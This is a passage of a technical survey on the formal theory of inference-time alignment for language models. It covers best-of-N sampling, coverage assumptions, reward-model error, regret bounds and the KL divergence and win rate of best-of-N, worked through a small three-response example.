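# Formal models and guarantees for aligning language model outputs at inference time

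## How can alignment at decoding time be modelled as choosing a whole output?

Inference-time alignment, or alignment at decoding time, steers a language model towards better responses without changing its weights. The usual alternative, fine-tuning, adjusts the weights to make good responses more likely. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning needs a training run, and often another one when the application, the users or the safety requirements change. Some people cannot fine-tune at all. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that builds an in-car assistant on another company's model and can only send prompts and collect replies. Inference-time methods instead use computation when the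 model answers, and *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats that computation as the resource to allocate.

A prompt, x, is the text that a user or a program sends to the model. A response, y, is the complete text that comes back. The model builds a response out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each token at random from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. Multiplying the successive token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response:

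π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y_1 | x) · π_ref(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π_ref(y_H | x, y_1, …, y_{H−1}),

where H is the number of tokens. The symbol π_ref stands for the base model, seen as this distribution over whole responses. Sampling settings belong to it too. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, stress that a temperature setting, or a rule that drops unlikely tokens, changes the distribution over finished responses, so π_ref has to mean what actually comes out of the sampler.

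A reward model, r̂, assigns a numerical score to a response y given a prompt x, so that responses can be compared. Developers usually fit it to human judgements about which of two responses is better. It is an imperfect approximation of the true reward, r*(x, y), which measures what developers care about, such as how helpful a person finds the response or whether a program passes its tests.

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use such a score. It draws N responses to the same prompt independently from the base model, scores each with r̂, and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 1, this is the same as sampling from the base model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the sequence of sampling, evaluating and selecting as a standard framework for the field.

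Reward-guided search brings the score in earlier, while the response is still incomplete. In its plainest form it reweights the next token:

probability of y_t ∝ π_ref(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) · exp(w · r̂(x, y_1, …, y_t)),

where w sets how hard the score pushes. Other versions, such as beam search, keep several partial responses going at once, extend the promising ones and drop the rest.

Hariri and colleagues picture all possible responses to a prompt as a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds a token, and each leaf is a finished response. Best-of-N compares leaves, so no candidate affects another until all are complete. Search over partial responses compares unfinished branches and moves computation between them. A model that rereads and revises its own draft does neither, because it works along a single path.

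### One prompt, one action, one reward

Most of the theory of best-of-N ignores the tree and treats a whole response as a single choice. This kind of problem is called a contextual bandit. A decision-maker sees a context, takes one action (an "arm", after the levers of slot machines) and receives a reward that depends on both. The episode then ends, so the action doesn't affect later contexts. For language models, the context is the prompt, the action is an entire response, and the reward is r*(x, y).

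The main argument for modelling alignment as the choice of a whole output is that a reward model, such as one for helpfulness, usually scores the finished answer rather than each token. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues from this that treating the full generation as one action may fit the problem better than treating each token as one. The paper makes this argument about training, but it applies equally well to selecting among finished samples.

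With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, this bandit problem has about 10^470 arms, too many to try or even list. The base model makes the problem manageable by proposing the arms worth considering. Any guarantee must therefore depend on how likely the base model is to propose good arms, a property theorists call coverage.

The other peculiarity is that the true reward is never observed. In an online bandit problem, a learner pulls an arm, observes its reward and uses that to choose the next arm. In best-of-N, the person running it sees r̂(x, y_i) for each draw but never r*(x, y_i). Another thousand draws therefore give no information about the true quality of any response, but they add candidates and so increase the chance of including one that r̂ overrates.

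This setting is much closer to an offline bandit problem, where the learner has a fixed record of past actions and their rewards and must commit to a policy without trying it out. Here a reward model, r̂, replaces the record, and it has already been fitted to ratings of responses when the inference-time problem begins. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) drew on offline reinforcement learning in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, whose set-up most later work adopts or disputes. They left the online version, in which an algorithm could consult the true reward or a high-quality verifier as it runs, for future research, and they took r̂ as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, drop that assumption and learn everything from data.

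The analogy with offline problems is not exact, since one can always draw new samples from the base model with more computation. Schweisthal and colleagues study a case closer to the standard offline problem. They use a log with one observed true reward per prompt to estimate, before deployment, how well best-of-N would perform at various values of N. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward model's score for the selected answer kept rising as N grew, while accuracy peaked and then fell, so the reward model's scores alone are not enough to estimate performance.

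### The same problem, token by token

The standard alternative is a Markov decision process, the general model of sequential decisions, with states, actions, rewards, and a transition rule that gives the next state. For language models, *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus every token so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token to the text.

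In most uses of sequential decision models, such as robotics, a learner has to find out what its actions do. In text generation, the effect of each action is already known, because it only appends a token. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this as the main appeal of the bandit formulation, since deterministic transitions leave no dynamics to explore and little is lost by omitting them.

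The same responses are best under both descriptions, provided that the reward comes only at the end. Any rule for picking tokens fixes a distribution over whole responses, by the multiplication above, and the chain rule of probability splits any distribution over whole responses into next-token distributions. Expected reward is the same sum over finished responses in either case, so the highest achievable value is the same and the same responses achieve it. *ArCHer* (2024) states a version of this equivalence for conversations, in which a policy that writes token by token has the same value whether its actions are taken to be utterances or tokens.

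*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) defines rewards on individual tokens. Unless those rewards add up to the reward for the whole response, choosing token by token and choosing a whole response are different problems. Rafailov and colleagues observe that the classical training pipeline uses both descriptions, fitting its reward model as though whole responses were the actions and then optimising token by token.

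Two formal models can agree on which responses are best but differ in how easy those responses are to find. Under the whole-output model, an algorithm can only sample complete responses, starting from the prompt. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm can also start from any partial response, sample the next step, read its probability and query an estimate of how promising the result is.

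A toy example shows how much that can save. Suppose the base model writes H binary digits by flipping a fair coin, and the only acceptable response is a string of H ones. A complete draw succeeds with probability 2^−H, so at H = 20 an acceptable response takes about a million complete draws on average. If a scorer can detect after each digit whether success is still possible, the sampler can reject wrong digits immediately. Each digit then takes two tries on average, for an expected total of 40 single-digit draws.

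Rohatgi and colleagues show that, in general, when a method draws whole responses and accepts or rejects each one, its running time scales with the largest ratio, over all responses, of the target's probability to the base model's. When a method accepts or rejects at each step with exact guidance, its running time scales with H times the largest such ratio at a single step, up to logarithmic factors. The whole-response ratio can reach 2^H even when no single-step ratio is above 2. But exact guidance requires the value function, which is the expected final weight of a partial response if the base model completes it. Computing this function is typically intractable.

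Without such guidance, good local choices can produce a poor response. Suppose a model starts with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely endings, and after B only one. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, starts with A and produces a response with probability 0.06, although the most likely response starts with B and has probability 0.4. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that greedy decoding finds the most likely response when that response has probability above one half, a guarantee that fails at one half or below. Above one half, each token of the response also has conditional probability above one half given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding always picks it.

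The reweighting formula for reward-guided search has a similar problem. To sample whole responses from the base model reweighted by the exponential of the score, a decoder needs next-token probabilities that depend on an average over every possible continuation. The usual token-level rules do not compute this average. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off their method sets between helpfulness and safety has an exact interpretation for complete responses but is only a heuristic inside a token-level decoder. A theorem about whole outputs therefore does not necessarily apply to a method that steers one token at a time.

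### Regret and sample-and-evaluate access

To say how well a method does, write J(π; x) for the expected true reward of a response to x drawn from the distribution π. Pick a comparator, π*, which is some response distribution with high true reward. If π̂ is the distribution of the method's output, with the luck of the draws included, then its regret is

Reg(π̂; x) = J(π*; x) − J(π̂; x).

Small regret means that the method does nearly as well as the comparator, and negative regret means that it does better.

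The best possible response is an impractical comparator because the base model might produce it only once in 10^50 draws, and no method with a realistic compute budget would come near it. Allowing any comparator gives a more useful kind of theorem, in which the bound on regret is tight for comparators close to the base model and looser for distant ones. Such bounds hold for one fixed prompt at a time. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that this loses no generality, since one can average over prompts at the end. They also replace expected reward with a win rate, the probability of beating a reference response, which changes the conclusion about best-of-N.

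The model also limits how an algorithm can access π_ref and r̂. Under sample-and-evaluate access, which Huang and colleagues defined in 2025, the algorithm can learn about them only by drawing responses y_1, …, y_N from the base model for a given prompt x and observing each response's probability π_ref(y_i | x) and score r̂(x, y_i). Its efficiency is measured by N, the number of responses drawn. The idea goes back to the 2024 paper on self-improvement, where the algorithm also sampled its prompts, observed probabilities but no external scores, and had its efficiency measured by the number of prompts times the number of responses per prompt.

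Counting draws makes it feasible to prove impossibility results. Nobody knows how to prove that every possible program needs a long running time to find a good response. It is much easier to prove that too few draws cannot contain the necessary information, and the result holds for any network architecture. However, the count ignores the length of each draw, so ten tokens count the same as ten thousand. It also ignores whether the draws run in parallel or one after another. Hariri and colleagues want researchers to report resources separately when no common unit fits them.

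Definitions of access also vary between papers. Sriraman and Block give the algorithm samples and scores but no probabilities, which suits commercial interfaces that return only text. Impossibility results proved for algorithms with access to probabilities also hold without that access, but positive results carry over only if the method doesn't use probabilities, as is the case for best-of-N.

The formal model leaves out the network's internal representations and adaptive prompting. Internal representations might help to pick out good responses, and Huang and colleagues list their use as an open direction. Adaptive prompting is excluded because every draw comes from the same π_ref(· | x), and appending a critique to a first draft before asking again changes x. One could treat the whole draft-and-critique routine as a single sampler and apply the theory to its final outputs, but the theory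 would then not cover the choices inside the routine.

Omitting later turns of a conversation is more serious. A clarifying question may be the best possible reply, but its value becomes clear only after the user answers. With whole responses as actions, *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) likewise models a single-turn task as a contextual bandit and a multi-turn task as a full decision process with real transitions. The text so far does not determine what a user or software tool will send back, so the argument from deterministic transitions no longer applies.

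### An example with three kinds of response

The following example, also used in later sections, is small enough to work out by hand. For a fixed prompt, the base model gives three kinds of response.

| Kind of response | Probability under π_ref | True reward r* | Score r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.899 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is exactly right about 999 responses in 1,000 and badly wrong about the remaining one. The comparator gives only good responses, in the same proportions relative to each other as the base model does.

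The comparator's expected true reward is 0.9. The base model's is 0.899 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.4496, so a single draw has a regret of about 0.45. Best-of-N returns a flawed response if any of the N draws is flawed. If none is flawed, it returns a good response if there is one and a mediocre response otherwise. At N = 10, the chances are about 1% for flawed, 64.5% for good and 34.5% for mediocre. The expected true reward is about 0.72, so ten queries reduce the regret to about 0.18.

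Changing one entry in the table, so that the third kind of response has a true reward of 1, makes its score correct but leaves every draw, probability and score the same. An algorithm with sample-and-evaluate access therefore cannot tell the two situations apart, however many samples it takes. Returning the third kind of response earns 0.9 less than the comparator if that response is flawed, while returning a good response instead loses 0.1 of reward if the third kind is excellent.

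## What must be assumed about the base model and the reward model?

Changing one hidden entry in the example's table left an algorithm unable to tell which response to return. If r̂ may be wrong about every response, no guarantee is possible, because the scores carry no information about r* and choosing by score is no better than choosing blindly. Even a perfect score doesn't help if the base model almost never writes a good response, since N draws are then unlikely to include one. Theorems about inference-time alignment therefore assume that good responses have a reasonable probability under the base model, and that the score is accurate on the responses the base model typically writes. Much of the disagreement between the theorems comes from how they quantify "reasonable" and "accurate".

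### How likely the base model is to write good responses

Let w(y) = π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), so that w(y) = 10 means the comparator is ten times as likely as the base model to write y. Four measures in the literature are based on this ratio.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, C | average of w(y) over responses drawn from π* | 10 |
| Worst-case coverage, C∞ | largest value of w(y) | 10 |
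| Coverage profile, Cov_M | probability that w(y) ≥ M for a response drawn from π* | 1 up to M = 10, then 0 |
| Excess-mass divergence, E_M | average of max(w(y) − M, 0) over responses drawn from π_ref | 1 − M/10 below M = 10, then 0 |

The example is easy because its comparator is the base model restricted to good responses, which have total probability 0.1. The ratio is then 10 for every good response and 0 for every other response. Whenever a comparator restricts the base model to a set of probability p, both C and C∞ equal 1/p, which is also the average number of draws needed to get a response in the set.

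The chance that N draws from π_ref include any member of a given set is at most N times the set's probability under π_ref. A method that selects from those draws can't return members of the set more often than that, however it selects. E_N, which is E_M with M = N, is the part of the comparator's probability above this limit, so no such method can reproduce it. With four draws in the example, a method returns a good response at most 40% of the time, and E_4 is the remaining 0.6 of the comparator's probability.

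The coverage profile, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, defined, counts all of the comparator's probability on responses with a high ratio, including the part that M draws could reproduce. That makes it the larger of the two: Sriraman and Block note that E_M equals Cov_M minus M times the base model's probability of the same responses. It is not much larger, though. Where w(y) is at least 2M, subtracting M from it removes at most half, so E_M is at least half of Cov_2M. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, connects the profile to C. Altogether,

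½ · Cov_2M ≤ E_M ≤ Cov_M ≤ C / M, and E_M = 0 once M ≥ C∞.

To push E_M below a tolerance ε, it is therefore enough to take M = C/ε or M = C∞, whichever is smaller.

C never exceeds C∞, but the gap between them can be very large. Suppose the comparator writes one response with probability 2^−H and the base model writes it with probability 4^−H, while the two agree closely on everything else. The ratio for that response is 2^H, so C∞ is at least 2^H. But the comparator writes this response so rarely that it adds only 2^−H × 2^H = 1 to C, and C stays near 2 for any H.

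C∞ can be far larger than C even in a simple example. If the base model writes 100 binary digits with a fair coin, and the comparator uses a coin that lands on one 60% of the time, C is 1.04^100, or about 50, and C∞ is 1.2^100, or about 83 million. The value of C∞ comes from the string of a hundred ones, which the comparator would almost never write. Only about one comparator response in 200 has a probability ratio of 1,000 or more. Huang and colleagues observe that softmax models, which turn numerical scores into probabilities by exponentiating them as language models do, can have an exponentially large C∞ when C is nearly constant. For this reason, they regard a bound on C∞ as a stringent assumption. C can also grow exponentially with length, and does in the coin example, though much more slowly there than C∞.

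KL divergence is a more familiar measure of the distance between distributions. It is the average of log w(y) over the comparator's responses, whereas the coverage profile gives the whole upper tail of log w(y). Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_M ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) / (log M − 1 + 1/M).

This bound suggests drawing around exp(KL/ε) samples for a loss of ε. KL usually grows with the length of the response, so this number quickly becomes too large to be practical.

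If the reward model's scores are perfect, the coverage profile nearly determines the regret of best-of-N. Chen and colleagues show that if Cov_M is at most ½ and N is at least 2M · log(1/ε), best-of-N has regret of at most Cov_M + ε for rewards between 0 and 1. Conversely, for every N there is a task with right-or-wrong rewards on which best-of-N has regret of at least ½ · Cov_2N. In the proof, a response is correct exactly when its ratio is at least 2N, so the probability that N draws from the base model include a correct response is at most half the probability that the comparator produces one.

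### How wrong the score may be

The squared reward error is

ε_RM² = average of (r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))² over responses drawn from π_ref.

In the example, only the flawed responses contribute. They have probability 0.001 and a gap of 1, so ε_RM² = 0.001.

Sriraman and Block prefer the pairwise error, ε_pw, which is an average over pairs of responses drawn from the base model. A pair's error is 1 if r̂ and r* rank the two responses in opposite orders, ½ if only one of r̂ and r* ties them, and 0 otherwise. In the example, r̂ ranks a pair wrongly when exactly one of the two responses is flawed, which has probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, so ε_pw is about 0.002.

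One argument for ε_pw is that it matches the pairwise judgements to which developers fit most reward models. Another is that multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the squared error but not best-of-N's choices. In the version of the example in which every score is correct, halving all the scores produces a squared error of about 0.056, which is 56 times the error of the score that ranks flawed responses first. A method that weights responses by exp(r̂/β) does behave differently after rescaling unless β is rescaled as well, so Sriraman and Block go too far when they extend the point to any selection algorithm.

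Their appendix shows that neither error controls the other. If r̂ = c · r*, the two rank every pair identically and ε_pw is zero, while the squared error is (c − 1)² times the average of r*², which grows without limit as c does. (On a fixed scale from 0 to 1 it could not exceed 1, so this extreme form needs unbounded rewards.)

A score can likewise have a tiny squared error but a large pairwise error. Sriraman and Block let a fraction p of responses have the highest possible reward and spread the true rewards of the others evenly between 0 and ε/2. The score adds or subtracts ε at random, so its squared error is ε². For two of the lower-reward responses, these random shifts have opposite signs half the time. The shifts then differ by 2ε, which outweighs the true difference of at most ε/2, so the score picks the wrong response as often as the right one. This gives a pairwise error of at least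 (1 − p)²/4, or about 0.2 when p = 0.1, however small ε is. These mistakes are all between responses of almost equal quality, so they barely affect expected reward, but each one counts fully in a win rate.

The reverse mismatch is more worrying if the goal is high expected reward. In another construction by Sriraman and Block, a set of responses with base-model probability 1/M all receive the same top score. The true reward is V on most of the set and zero on a small part of probability ε, chosen to include the responses that the method favours. As ε shrinks, both ε_pw and E_M go to zero, but the method still loses at least V · εM, where V can be arbitrarily large. So when rewards are unbounded, a small pairwise error and good coverage do not together limit the loss of expected reward. With rewards capped at 1, the proof guarantees a loss of only εM.

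Both errors share a weakness because they are averages over the base model's own responses. Scores for responses that the base model rarely writes can be very wrong and still barely raise either average, yet a selection method is designed to return those responses.

### A loss that more samples cannot remove

Coverage limits how much damage that weak point can do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward error over responses from any distribution π satisfies

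average of |r̂ − r*| under π ≤ √(C(π) · ε_RM²),

where C(π) is the coverage of π. For the comparator in the example, the right-hand side is √(10 × 0.001) = 0.1. The actual error there is zero, because the score is exactly right about good responses. But consider a different score, one that overrates every good response by 0.1 and is correct elsewhere. Its squared error is 0.1 × 0.1², again 0.001, and this time the error under the comparator is the full 0.1. A bound on ε_RM² alone cannot distinguish a slight, widespread error from a rare and total one.

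Huang and colleagues prove that a loss of about this size is unavoidable in the worst case. Fix a prompt and a base model, and pick any method and any C from 16 up to the largest coverage possible for that base model. Then there are a true reward, a score with squared error of at most ε_RM², and a comparator with coverage of at most C, for which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε_RM²).

N does not appear in the bound, since extra draws reveal nothing about r*.

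An argument with two possible true rewards shows where the square root comes from. Let A and B be disjoint sets of responses, each with base-model probability 1/C, and let the score be 0 for every response. The true reward is either δ on A and 0 elsewhere, or δ on B and 0 elsewhere. In both cases the squared error is δ²/C, so if the squared error can be at most ε_RM², δ can be as large as √(C · ε_RM²). The comparator is the base model restricted to whichever set has true reward δ, and it has coverage C.

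The method observes the same things in both worlds, so its output has the same distribution in both. That distribution can't put more than half its probability on A and more than half on B. In at least one world, the method's expected reward is therefore at most δ/2 while the comparator's is δ, and its regret is at least half of √(C · ε_RM²). If C = 100 and the score's typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the regret is at least 0.5, or half the scale.

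The full proof has to work for whatever base model it is given, which may not divide so neatly into sets. It also starts from a score of zero everywhere. The method's output distribution, π̂, is then fixed, and the proof chooses r* to exploit it. If π̂ has moved far from the base model, with coverage above C/8, the proof takes the base model itself as the comparator and lowers the true reward of the responses that π̂ favours. If π̂ has stayed close, the comparator mixes the base model with the distribution that has the largest possible coverage, and r* rises on the responses this comparator favours. Moving far from the base model risks trusting an empty score, and staying close risks missing an opportunity. (In this version r* may take negative values, which the argument with A and B avoids.)

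The theorem gives a worst-case bound, so no method can do better than it on every problem with the same C and ε_RM. A method can still do better on some problems; in the example, always returning a good response gives zero regret.

### Do real base models have good coverage?

Practitioners take it for granted that pretraining gives the base model reasonable coverage, which *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) calls a central premise of post-training. Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to believe this: predicting the next token improves coverage faster than it improves KL divergence. Suppose that a response has probability 0.001 under the training distribution and is missing from a sample of 500 texts. A model fitted to the sample may give it probability zero. KL divergence from the training distribution is then infinite, because the log of the probability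 ratio is infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001. Their main theorem generalizes this with a bound on the coverage profile that does not explicitly depend on the length of the response.

They tested the idea on small transformers that read a graph and write a path through it. In one experiment, 90% of the training graphs followed one rule for choosing among valid paths and 10% followed the opposite rule. KL divergence fell throughout training, but in the second half the model lost coverage of the rarer graphs as it fitted the common ones better. For large N, the coverage profile predicted success within N attempts better than KL did. In another experiment, KL at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile did not change with path length.

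The researchers could compute the profile only because these are toy tasks whose training distribution they built themselves. The theorem also assumes that the model family can represent that distribution, and it guarantees coverage of the training data rather than of good answers. If only a tenth of the training distribution's responses to a prompt are correct, a shortfall of ε in covering the data can become a loss of 10ε on the task.

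For real tasks, *TailSFT* (2026) substitutes pass@K (the proportion of problems for which at least one of K samples is correct) at large K. This is sensible where answers are either right or wrong, because C = 1/p if a single sample is correct with probability p and the comparator is the base model restricted to correct answers.

Measured this way, coverage is broad but incomplete. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results for 1,024 samples per problem on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. A Qwen base model solved 23 of them at least once, and a Gemma base model solved 20. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the Qwen model solved 238 of 377. If all 1,024 samples for an AIME problem fail, p is probably below 0.3%, which would put C above 300, and C might be many orders of magnitude larger.

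Estimating coverage from the average success rate overstates it when some problems are harder than others. If every problem had a 10% success rate, 50 samples would solve 99.5% of them. If the model instead always solved one problem in ten and never solved the rest, the average would still be 10%, but extra samples would solve no more problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that in general, when success rates vary, the usual curve 1 − (1 − s)^n is only an upper limit, where s is the average success rate and n is the number of samples. When there are many very hard problems, the share still unsolved may fall only as a power law, n^−α. With α = ½, each halving of that share takes four times as many samples.

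The model being sampled has often been trained with reinforcement learning, which can raise or lower coverage. After training on mathematics, the Qwen model's count on AIME rose from 23 to 25 and the Gemma model's fell from 20 to 18. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* traces such changes to questions with success rates near one in N, so a difference of two problems is weak evidence about either model. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) found that the effect also differed between two model sizes. Reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 from 0.512 to 0.483 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and left it about level, at 0.642 against 0.633, for a 4-billion-parameter model.

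The length limit was the main obstacle for the larger model. More than a fifth of the untrained model's samples ran past 4,000 tokens, against 1.2% after training. Adding instructions to the prompt raised the small untrained model's pass@256 to 0.544 and lowered the large one's to 0.558. Coverage therefore depends on the prompt and sampling settings as well as the model, so a benchmark figure may not carry over to another configuration. Single-attempt accuracy is not a reliable measure of coverage either, since *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that it can improve while success over 256 attempts gets worse.

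There is also experimental evidence that coverage matters in the way the theory requires, although it comes from training rather than inference. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used fine-tuning to raise or lower a model's initial probability of writing a target string, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. Models that practically never wrote the target failed to learn it. Such training learns from the model's own samples, so, like best-of-N, it fails when none of them is good.

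### Could a user check the assumptions for one prompt?

If answers can be checked automatically, a user can estimate the success rate by drawing n samples and counting the correct ones. If all n fail, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 256 failures, it could be 1% or 10^−50, so the user can't tell whether more sampling is worthwhile. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts success over 10,000 attempts from dozens to hundreds of samples, but could not measure single-attempt success rates below one in 10,000 with its sampling budget. It also makes these predictions for sets of problems, where the easier problems help to fit the curve. For a single prompt, confirming good coverage takes roughly as many draws as finding a good response.

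This check is also hardest to run where it would help most. Someone who can verify answers already has r* and has little need for a reward model. For helpfulness or style, no program can count successes, and π_ref(y | x) alone is not enough to compute coverage, which also depends on the comparator's unknown probabilities. Chen and colleagues mention one exception, in which the distribution to be matched comes from a teacher network whose probabilities are available.

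The reward error is no easier to check. To estimate ε_RM² for a prompt, a user needs true ratings for a sample of base-model responses. In the example, a random sample of 100 responses would contain no flawed ones about 90% of the time, and the user would then estimate both errors as zero. Yet best-of-N with 100 draws would return a flawed response nearly 10% of the time. The user would need to rate about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed response.

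Checking the highest-scoring responses is more informative than measuring the reward model's average error. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores that four reward models gave to correct and incorrect answers to one GSM8K question, all written by a small Gemma model. For the best of the four, ArmoRM, the highest-scoring incorrect answer ranked below the highest-scoring correct one, so taking more samples would lead best-of-N to a correct answer. A theorem based only on average error would have predicted poor results for large N. Checking the top score also takes few ratings. In the example, a user who draws 1,000 responses and rates only the highest-scoring one finds the flaw 63% of the time.

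## How far does best-of-N move a model, and what does it gain if the score is right?

If r̂ ranks responses exactly as r* does, extra draws can only help best-of-N. But they also move its output further from what the base model would normally write. Developers usually want to limit that movement because the base model has abilities that the score doesn't measure. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats a small KL divergence from the base model as a sign that the model has largely kept those abilities. For best-of-N, both the movement and the gain have short formulas that depend only on N.

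### The distribution of the selected response

Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from π_ref scores no higher than y, so a response with F(y) = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the base model's responses. Suppose for now that scores are continuous and two draws never tie. If y is drawn from π_ref, F(y) is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of scores, because a tenth of the draws land in the top tenth, a tenth in the next, and so on.

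Best-of-N returns the draw with the highest F. This highest value is below u only if all N draws are below u, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is the derivative, N·u^(N−1). The distribution of the selected response is therefore

π_N(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · N · F(y)^(N−1).

Best-of-N changes a response's probability according to its rank, not the size of its score. With N = 4, the very best responses become four times as likely as under the base model, a median response becomes half as likely (4 × 0.5³), and one at the tenth percentile becomes 0.004 times as likely (4 × 0.1³).

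The KL divergence from the base model is the average of the log of this weight over best-of-N's own outputs:

KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · [log N + (N−1)·log u] du = log N − (N−1)/N.

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/N under the density N·u^(N−1).

The win rate against a single draw from the base model is even easier, since F(y) is the probability that y beats such a draw. Averaging F over best-of-N's outputs gives

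∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · u du = N/(N+1).

Beirami and colleagues reach the same number without calculus. Best-of-N gets N draws and its opponent gets one. Each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(N + 1).

For N = 4, the KL divergence is log 4 − 3/4 = 0.636 nats and the win rate is 0.80. For N = 100, they are 3.615 nats and 0.990. Neither quantity depends on the prompt, the model or the reward, as long as scores don't tie.

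Coverage, the average of the weight itself over best-of-N's outputs, grows much faster than KL. It equals N²/(2N−1), or about N/2. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives a chi-squared divergence of (N−1)²/(2N−1), which agrees with this because chi-squared is coverage minus one. Going from 4 draws to 100 adds about 3 nats of KL but raises coverage from 2.3 to 50. A method can therefore have a small KL divergence from the base model while concentrating heavily on responses that the base model rarely writes.

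### When outputs are discrete

Language models write discrete text, and the same response can come up twice. Many papers nevertheless used log N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. For discrete responses with distinct scores, the exact distribution is

π_N(y | x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

where F⁻(y) is the probability of scoring strictly below y. The highest-scoring draw is y when all N draws score at most as high as y and they don't all score lower.

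Their simplest example is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 is better. Best-of-N returns 0 with probability 2^−N, so for large N it almost always returns 1. Its KL divergence approaches but never exceeds log 2, about 0.693, while the formula's value is already 0.809 at N = 5 and keeps growing with N. The win rate cannot exceed 0.75 because the opponent also outputs 1 half the time and ties.

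Mroueh's proof shows why the formula can overestimate the KL divergence but never underestimate it. Sampling from the base model is equivalent to picking a rank between 0 and 1 at random and looking up the response at that rank. Best-of-N is equivalent to picking N ranks and looking up the response at the highest. The KL divergence between the two distributions of ranks is exactly log N − (N−1)/N. By the data processing inequality, applying the same lookup to both distributions cannot increase the divergence, and it may shrink the divergence if many ranks map to one response. Mroueh uses exponential random variables instead of ranks, but the argument is the same. The proof also allows tied scores, which Beirami and colleagues had assumed do not occur.

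The formula's error depends on the prompt. If no response has probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2N(N−1)δ. For a long answer with δ = 10^−9, that is under 0.00002 at N = 100. But if the top-scoring response has probability ε and Nε is large, the error grows roughly like log(Nε). Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and found the formula loose at about N = 20 on prompts whose answers vary little, such as "What is the capital of France?"

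The running example has three kinds of response, and responses of the same kind have the same score. Breaking ties at random leaves the proportions within each kind unchanged, so we can treat each kind as a single response. Best-of-10 then has a KL divergence of 0.895 and a win rate by the score of 0.777, compared with 1.403 and 0.909 from the formulas.

Published comparisons that plot reward against the formula therefore make best-of-N look somewhat worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate of the divergence, computed from N and the base model's probability of the selected response. It never exceeds the formula and stays close to the true divergence in their numerical examples. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. This held in tens of thousands of random test cases, but they have not proved it.

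### The tilted distribution

To judge whether best-of-N spends its KL well, one needs to know the best that any method could do. Suppose a developer wants the distribution that maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, which is the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The answer is the tilted distribution,

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z,

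where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A small β pushes hard towards high scores, and a large β leaves the base model almost unchanged. (Some papers write β for the inverse of this quantity.)

The proof is short. Substituting the definition of π_β into KL(π ‖ π_β) and rearranging gives, for any distribution π,

average score under π − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π_β. It follows that π_β also has the highest average score of any distribution with the same KL divergence or less. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) uses the same calculation to show that near-optimal methods must resemble the tilted distribution: if π has KL divergence no larger than that of π_β and an average score within ε of π_β's, then KL(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε/β.

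Computing Z would require summing over all possible responses, so nobody can sample from π_β directly. Best-of-N avoids this problem. So does the softened version in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which picks one of the N draws at random using the tilted weights.

In the running example, best-of-10 comes close to the optimum. Its average score is 0.7286, and the tilted distribution with the same KL divergence (β is about 0.177) scores less than 0.0001 higher.

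### Best-of-N nearly maximises win rate for its KL

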